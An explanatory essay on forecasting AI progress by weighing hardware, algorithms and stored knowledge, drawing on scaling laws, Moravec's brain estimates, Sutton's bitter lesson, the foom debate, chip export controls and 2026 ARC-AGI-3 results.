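# Hardware, software and stored knowledge: dividing up intelligence to forecast AI progress

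## What hardware, software and stored knowledge mean

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) divide what a person or computer needs to solve problems into hardware, software and stored knowledge. Hardware, or compute, is the physical capacity to calculate. Software in the strict sense means algorithms, the procedures by which a system learns and thinks. Stored knowledge is information already acquired and kept in a memory, a book, a database or a trained neural network. The three grow in different ways. Companies can buy more chips if factories can make them. A better algorithm may take years to find but then costs almost nothing to copy. Knowledge builds up as people or machines find things out. A forecast of AI progress therefore depends a good deal on which of the three the forecaster believes is driving it.

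Mental arithmetic uses all three. To multiply 17 by 24, a person needs a brain that can hold a few numbers at once (hardware), a method such as multiplying 17 by 20 and by 4 and adding the results (an algorithm), and the times tables (stored knowledge). One ingredient can partly replace another. Someone who never learned that 7 times 4 is 28 can add four sevens instead, though this takes longer and strains the memory more. No method is needed if the person did the same multiplication yesterday and remembers that the answer is 408.

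AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat top human players of the board game Go, had the same parts. Its designers began by using a database of expert human games to train a neural network, a large collection of numbers (parameters, or weights) that are adjusted during training. The trained network rated possible moves. During play, an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search explored continuations using such ratings, and the chips determined how many it could explore in the time allowed. The network could produce a respectable move from a single calculation without the search, but the program played much better with it.

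### Turing's child machine and Cattell's two abilities

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) drew an early version of the division in his paper on the imitation game, in which a computer has to pass for a human in typed conversation. He dealt with hardware quickly. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and guessed that 10⁹ would be enough for the game, about half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Speed did not worry him, since the machine parts that correspond to nerve cells already ran about a thousand times faster than the cells. The hard part was the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that some sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job. (That comes to roughly 1.1 billion digits, close to the storage he had allowed.)

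Turing wanted something quicker, so he considered what produces an adult mind, and named its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He proposed programming a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". His three components only partly match hardware, software and knowledge. The initial state corresponds to the learning algorithm, while education and other experience both supply knowledge. Hardware is not on his list, since it was for engineers to provide. Turing also remarked that mechanism and writing were almost the same thing for his purposes, which matters for neural networks.

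Psychologists reached a related distinction by testing adults. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, traces it to a 1943 paper by Raymond Cattell, who held that adults have two kinds of mental capacity. Fluid ability is a general power to see relations between things, new or old. Crystallised ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which fluid ability originally formed but which no longer require insight. Brown reads the letters between Cattell and the neuropsychologist Donald Hebb as suggesting that Cattell took both concepts from Hebb, who called them "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". Hebb had come to the idea through brain surgery patients, four of whom had lost their left frontal lobes with no apparent drop in IQ. He later argued that a person may need intellectual power to arrive at a superior response but not to keep it.

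Ageing gives the best-known evidence that processing speed and stored knowledge can move in opposite directions. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* summarises research which found that processing speed falls almost in a straight line from early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing until the 60s. The Psychologist reported similar results from a study in which people matched symbols to digits fastest at 18 but did best on vocabulary in their late 60s or early 70s.

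### The same terms for machines

In *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025) applied Cattell's terms to AI and defined them more precisely. He defines crystallised knowledge as any data object that encodes information relevant to the task, such as a trained network or a dataset the system can look things up in. Capacity for thought is the compute available for thinking through a problem, plus the algorithms that determine how that compute is used. Crystallised intelligence is the performance a system reaches with very little thinking, for instance in one pass through a network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement over this that comes from using the full capacity for thought.

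If a model solves 40 out of 100 problems when it must answer at once and 70 when it can reason at length, its crystallised intelligence on that test is 40 and its fluid intelligence is the extra 30. Fluid intelligence defined this way can be measured, but it differs somewhat from Cattell's concept, which was an ability that a person has. Cotton-Barratt's version is a difference between two scores, and it depends partly on what the system knows, because reasoning at length doesn't help if the concepts are poor. He concedes that clean definitions are hard to give for people, whose reasoning relies on learned concepts and rules of thumb. His capacity for thought combines hardware and algorithms, so his split has two parts where the forecasters' division has three.

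A large language model is a current system that has all three. Its developers first train it to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which is called pretraining. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. Developers count the compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb that is still in use. For each token, the chips multiply by every parameter and add up the results, so running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N more, for a total of 6N.

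Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses 67 million tokens in each training step. With that many tokens, one training step for Kimi K2 Thinking takes 6 × 32 billion × 67 million FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Running the model takes about 64 billion FLOP per token, so reasoning for 10,000 tokens before answering takes about 640 trillion FLOP.

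The gap between 1.1 trillion and 32 billion comes from an algorithm called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses it, along with multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.

| Ingredient | What it is in a language model | How researchers count it |
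|---|---|---|
| Hardware (compute) | Chips, and the calculation they do in training and at run time | FLOP: about 6 per active parameter per token in training, 2 when the model runs |
| Algorithms | Architecture, such as a mixture of experts; optimiser; training method; search or step-by-step reasoning at run time | Compute saved at equal performance |
| Stored knowledge | Training data, weights, and outside documents that the model can consult | Tokens of text, number of parameters |

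In practice the rows overlap. The same weights let a model name the capital of Peru and carry a digit in long addition, and the file that holds them has no separate sections for facts and methods. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model whose first few mixture-of-experts layers use a fixed formula to choose which experts process each token, based on the token's identity. The later layers choose experts using scores that the network computes with its trained weights. Both procedures do the same job, but engineers wrote the first and training produced the second, so a strict classification would put them in different rows.

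Compute also turns into knowledge. Training is a very long calculation over the data, and it produces a set of weights that anyone with a copy can use with a tiny fraction of the compute. In that sense the weights are stored calculation, like the remembered 408. Some systems also use compute to produce the data they train on, as AlphaGo did by playing games against itself.

### Scaling laws, compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

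Because the ingredients are so entangled, researchers usually convert them into a common unit, training compute. They start from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. The error in question is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as data and compute were not in short supply. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, used the results to design one called Chinchilla, and fitted this formula:

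L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other two terms are the part that increasing N and D can reduce. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

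For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, the unrounded fit implies a loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible, meaning that more compute and data could remove it. Ten times the compute, with model and data each about 3.2 times as large, would cut the reducible part by about a third, to 0.104. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the fitting method is still widely used, but slopes differ between experimental settings, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any such law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Loss also measures how well a model predicts text, which is not the same as how useful the model is.

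A scaling law lets us express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, take a model trained with compute C, add the improvement, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without it would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C. If a model trained with a new technique on 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained without it on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is 5.

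The examples from Davidson and colleagues come from across the table. Letting a model retrieve text similar to the passage it is predicting, which adds stored knowledge, improved performance on one dataset as much as multiplying training compute by more than 43, though the gain was smaller on others. Prompting a model to think step by step matched a more than ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce, so part of the gain comes from run-time hardware. They worked from other people's published results and did not have high confidence in any single figure. They also warn that a technique that matches five times the training compute on one benchmark may not make a model as useful overall as five times the compute would, because many such techniques help only in a narrow field.

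A single number for the gain from a new algorithm may also mislead because the gain can vary with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one at compute C. When f changes with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a gain measured on a small model does not carry over to a large one.

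Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain in efficiency. A developer who spends 10²⁵ FLOP with methods 20 times as efficient as those of a reference year has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶. The idea goes back at least to work on image recognition in 2020, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier.

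Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements in one small model, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. The research group Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. The software factor in effective compute therefore includes both ingenuity and knowledge.

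The ingredients are not fully interchangeable. In the Chinchilla formula, if the data stay at 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the reducible loss falls from 0.157 towards 0.075 but no lower. A hundred times the compute, spread over both model and data, would bring it to about 0.069, which is lower than unlimited chips could reach with fixed data. Such shortages need not last, however, because chips can generate new training data, a better method can get more out of the old data, and a model can consult documents that it never saw in training. Forecasters disagree about which ingredient limits the growth of AI capability at a given time, and about how long the others will fail to make up for it.

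## The case that hardware drives progress

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI progress was disappointing largely because computers were too slow. He compared the computers of the day with animal nervous systems and found them about a million times less powerful. He thought electronics could close the gap in a decade.

Moravec compared AI research to early aviation. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines struggled to achieve it. With enough power, he wrote, "anything will fly," even a shingle, and the finer points of aerodynamics were easier to work out once people had some bad aeroplanes to learn from. He saw AI researchers with slow computers as being like the early inventors, because they had to look for efficient methods that might not exist. On faster machines they could try inefficient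 methods, compare the results and improve the best ones. Moravec therefore expected more hardware to produce better algorithms too.

### The brain as a yardstick

To work out how much computing power was enough, Moravec compared computer vision with human vision. In 1976 he estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole image of a million pixels. A PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision.

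His better-known estimate came two decades later. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second,

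or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest step. It assumes that all brain tissue computes about as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does. Moravec counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neurons would give a factor of 1,000 and a total of only 1 million MIPS. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he based an earlier estimate on neuron counts, evidently different ones, and got 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the later figure.

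Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one. At chess, it therefore matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

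Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy covered the neuroscience in far more detail. Estimates based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software. Moravec's 10¹⁴ falls within this range, although he counted instructions, which are not quite equivalent to FLOP.

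Chips have since passed these figures. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. The numbers in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* imply that one H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, 20 times Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec had predicted that $1,000 machines would reach his estimate in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was good, although an H100 costs far more than that.

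In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that fast hardware still needs the right software, calling sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He estimated that processor performance for the price doubled about every year, while software developers' productivity doubled about every six years. Over six years, hardware would therefore improve 64-fold and programming twofold. Kurzweil's main plan for developing the software was to copy the brain's methods, and he expected detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. He also pointed to neural networks and other self-organising methods, which later led to today's language models.

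### Did the hardware sit idle?

Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990 without becoming intelligent, which suggests that researchers lacked methods rather than machines. Moravec faced this objection in the same month as his essay, in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976), a note filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Its writer doubted that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. The writer called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false", but granted that the shortest path to AI might include a millionfold increase in processing power.

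Moravec answered in 1998 that AI had not received the faster hardware. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold over those thirty years, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more researchers. In the 1970s they used PDP-10s, which provided just under 1 MIPS. By the mid-1980s a $10,000 workstation provided the same, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer did. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars over long distances. Chess was an exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout, and chess programs kept improving, which supported Moravec's case.

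In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec accepted that the rival view could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

This history shows that slow computers were enough to hold the field back, but it is weaker evidence that fast ones would have been enough to move it forward. By Moravec's account, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's speed, but their owners had more valuable uses for them than AI research. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 2008, nine years before Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A defender of hardware can reply that matching the brain's speed is the wrong test, because training takes much more computation. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters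 and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Roadrunner would have needed about ten years for that, even at full speed and with the transformer already invented.

If methods lag behind hardware, someone might discover the "secret sauce" of AI when the computing power to run it is already cheap and plentiful, a possibility raised in an essay from the Foresight Institute. Forecasters call this unused computing power an overhang, and it would let a new algorithm take effect very quickly.

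### Sutton's bitter lesson

Moravec had also noticed that faster computers suit a different kind of program. Around 10 MIPS, good programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (learning from reward), turned this into a general rule: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, and the difference becomes significant over periods slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers treat their computing power as fixed and improve their systems by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method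 and far more computation.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. Most chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue won by searching deeply. Go researchers spent years trying to avoid search, but success came from large-scale search combined with learning from self-play. In the 1970s, speech systems with built-in facts about words and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

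Sutton argues that cheap computation determines which algorithms succeed. His essay is often read as saying that only hardware matters, but search and learning are algorithms, and somebody had to invent versions that worked. He objects to people writing their discoveries into a system by hand, not to knowledge in general, and the systems he praises learned from huge training sets. Even his successful examples kept some human design. According to Moravec, Deep Blue had a database of openings and endgames, and its team tuned the scoring of positions with grandmasters. Sutton notes that vision networks kept convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. He chose his four cases with hindsight, so we can't infer from them how often researchers added computation to a general method without making progress.

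### What the scaling laws added

Scaling laws let developers estimate the benefit of more compute before they paid for it. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss fell smoothly as compute increased, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's depth and width made little difference within a wide range. This supports the hardware view because it meant a company could get a predictable improvement by buying more compute, without a new idea.

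Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Their model Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but performed better, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. The gains from more hardware were therefore predictable, but they also depended on knowing how to divide compute between model size and training data.

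The Chinchilla formula, in the version that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, shows how the returns diminish. The table increases model size and data equally.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 0.053 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.046 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so halving that loss takes almost 50 times the compute. The first tenfold increase adds nine times Chinchilla's training compute. The third adds 900 times Chinchilla's compute and yields less than half the improvement. At this rate, hardware can drive steady progress only if it grows exponentially.

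### How fast hardware is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the 50-fold increase needed to halve the reducible loss by compute alone takes about two and a half years. But training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from spending more money, and a 50-fold increase would make a training run about 20 times as expensive.

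Companies have so far been able to pay for more compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading laboratories can outpace this for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the capacity in operation. If OpenAI and Anthropic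 started with 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

Epoch AI concludes that the story of AI progress "is dominated by scale", but its own capabilities index, on the same page, fits this less well. The index rose by about 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, yet Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training compute over the whole period. Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, so hardware may explain part of the faster rise, but developers first had to learn how to train them.

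### Chip restrictions as a test

US export controls restrict China's hardware much more than its access to published methods, so they provide a partial natural test of how much hardware matters. Ben Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They used satellite images of its cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, or about 5% using the figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 on Epoch AI's trends page. The national gap looks similar or wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put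 Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

With compute growing fivefold a year, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's compute is about 20 months behind in compute. The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by about four months since January. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they are only a rough guide to China's position. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

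Chinese companies' progress is only limited evidence that hardware matters less than its advocates think, because these companies could rent Nvidia processors in data centres abroad and were not confined to Chinese chips. They also used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This gave them knowledge that American companies had used their own compute to produce. Some also found methods that needed less compute, as DeepSeek did for its V3 model.

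The first two of these became harder on 19 November 2026, when a US rule began requiring licences for large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. We would expect such a delay if compute were the bottleneck, but so far it is only the company's reported expectation.

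OpenAI and Anthropic were making distillation harder over the same period. *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, from The Information, describes this pressure alongside the chip restrictions, and the overlap makes any slowdown hard to attribute to either one. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, is already late, and one of The Business Times' sources partly blames the safeguards against distillation. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

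## The case that better algorithms drive progress

If a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, a much better one might make most of today's hardware unnecessary. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a strong version of this idea in blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought an AI's architecture would matter far more than how much knowledge its builders put into it.

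Some ideas make a whole class of problems easier at once, as calculus did for problems about motion. Yudkowsky expected that a few deep insights into how minds learn would do the same for intelligence. Knowledge would follow, because a system that learns well could collect facts for itself. Hanson replied that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

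A system with a better architecture can also help to design the next one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that agriculture, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use the gains to grow a larger brain, speed up their neurons or improve the low-level algorithms in their neural circuits. An AI could do all of these, and it could rewrite its software without waiting for a new chip factory. In the debate, Yudkowsky used the word "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world while the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools, had not.

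Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that redesigning a mind can make it more intelligent. He points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Fossil dates put both at around two million years, so evolution apparently did not need more and more time for each gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weak evidence for the importance of better algorithms, because brain volume roughly tripled over the same period, so evolution may mostly have been adding hardware.

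*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also sets out the opposite view. In many computing tasks, each equal gain in performance requires several times as much computing power as the last. If designing minds is like that, the easy improvements will soon run out, and a million AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann will not achieve much more than one. Yudkowsky leaves the size of the returns open because nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate it.

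### Recalcitrance and overhangs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question in a more general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a laboratory doubles its research effort while each improvement becomes twice as hard, progress continues at the same speed. Bostrom expected the effort to rise steeply, first because a promising AI would attract money and researchers, and later because the AI would do much of the work. He judged recalcitrance separately for algorithms, content (his word for stored knowledge) and hardware.

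Bostrom suggests that algorithms might turn out to be easy to improve near human level if one missing insight had been holding back everything else. The system could then go from well below human ability to well above it in one step. Slow progress beforehand would not rule this out. Suppose a program uses whichever of its two parts performs better: a set of hand-written routines that scores 50 and gains a point a year, or a general reasoner that scores 10 and doubles its score every year. After two years the program's score has risen only to 52, while the reasoner's has risen to 40. In the third year the reasoner reaches 80, and so does the program. Anyone who had tested the parts separately would have seen this jump coming. Bostrom's scenario is possible, but a single missing idea seldom holds back a technology this much, and he gives no special reason why intelligence should be different.

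The jump would be largest if the algorithm came last. If a company with 500,000 chips discovered an algorithm that does the work of one human researcher on 1,000 chips, it would have the equivalent of 500 researchers on the first day. If it had found the algorithm when it owned only 1,000 chips, and had then multiplied its stock by 2.5 each year, it would have needed almost seven years to reach 500.

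Better algorithms could also let AI use the knowledge already stored in text. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is more than 450 times as much. An AI that suddenly became able to understand all this text would acquire an enormous amount of knowledge very quickly, and Bostrom counted such a content overhang among the reasons to expect a fast transition.

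But each overhang can be used only once. After an AI has used all the existing text and chips, it has to wait for more. Developers may also use up the overhang long before their systems reach human level, because anyone who can improve a weak program by giving it more chips or text will do so. Chinchilla was trained on 450 lifetimes' worth of reading and was still far below human level at most work. Bostrom's defenders can answer that a system below some threshold may be unable to use the material at all. But then the prediction of a jump depends on that threshold, and they need to explain why there should be one.

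Events since 2020 mostly support the critics. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, says that from 2019 to 2024 language models kept improving through more training data and compute, with no further changes to the architecture. That description omits advances such as mixture of experts and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, but none of those was a missing insight of the kind Bostrom described. Models learned from large amounts of text while they were still poor reasoners, so the unused supplies of text and chips shrank as the models improved.

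Researchers did find some smaller overhangs, such as step-by-step prompting, discovered in 2022, which drew on an ability that existing language models already had. Chips that are fully in use can also be running inefficient algorithms. If someone found an algorithm with a compute-equivalent gain of 100, every data centre running the old methods could switch to it, which would be like adding 99 more data centres for each one in use. An algorithm that needed far fewer examples could also learn more from the text already used to train current models. This kind of overhang grows with the stock of chips, but nobody knows whether a single step could produce so large a gain.

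### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Test scores are a poor guide to whether an AI has a better learning algorithm, because developers can raise them in other ways. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google and later a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, argued that unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can produce skill at any known task. He gives the example of a program that stores good responses to a vast number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the response to the most similar one. With enough data, this program could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to generalise.

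OpenAI Five, an AI trained on 45,000 years of play, beat top human players of the video game Dota 2. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found reliable ways to defeat it. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Built-in knowledge, like extensive training, can make a program seem more intelligent than it is. An engineer who solves an IQ test question and writes the solution into a program has shown intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

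Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Without its sums over different courses of training, the formula is roughly:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant information built into the system, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the training examples cover. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. If priors and experience add up to 0.2 for the first system and 0.8 for the second, the first gets four times the score on that task.

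In Chollet's formula, extra data and built-in knowledge lower the score unless they bring more skill, so a high score points to a good learning algorithm. But the formula leaves out computation, and Chollet discusses efficiency in computing, time and energy separately. A method that learned from a few examples by searching through billions of possible rules could score very well. His definition is therefore better at separating algorithms from knowledge than from hardware.

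### The ARC tests

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

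Language models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did badly on the ARC-AGI test, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest ones still did in March 2026, after years of rapid growth in training compute. Scores rose when researchers changed the method. In 2024 a contest entry that trained further on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 models then made progress by reasoning at length. This is good evidence that pretraining on more data was not enough. But the new methods also needed computing power. One version of o3 used about $4,500 of it per puzzle, and only a year later had the cost fallen to about $12, with GPT-5.2.

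ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, chooses from a few actions, and gets no instructions, so it has to discover even the goal. People can solve all the games. For each level that an AI completes, the score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a cap for AIs that do better than people. An AI that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. Counting actions is a way of counting experience, the quantity in Chollet's formula.

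ARC Prize tests models in two set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results in the table below, and Faisal (2026) reports the later ones in *ARC Prize 2026*. The July score is from ARC Prize's *Results*.

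| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score of the four models tested at launch. The next generation did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra on the adapted set-up was using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AIs learned to finish the games.

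### Algorithms, compute and data in the ARC results

The comparison between set-ups comes closest to isolating the effect of an algorithm, because the model's weights stay the same. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up for $26,098 and 98.6% on the adapted one for $17,332. It scored much higher for about a third less money, so neither extra knowledge nor extra computing can explain the difference. Extra thinking also mattered less once the model could remember its earlier thoughts. Across six reasoning settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one.

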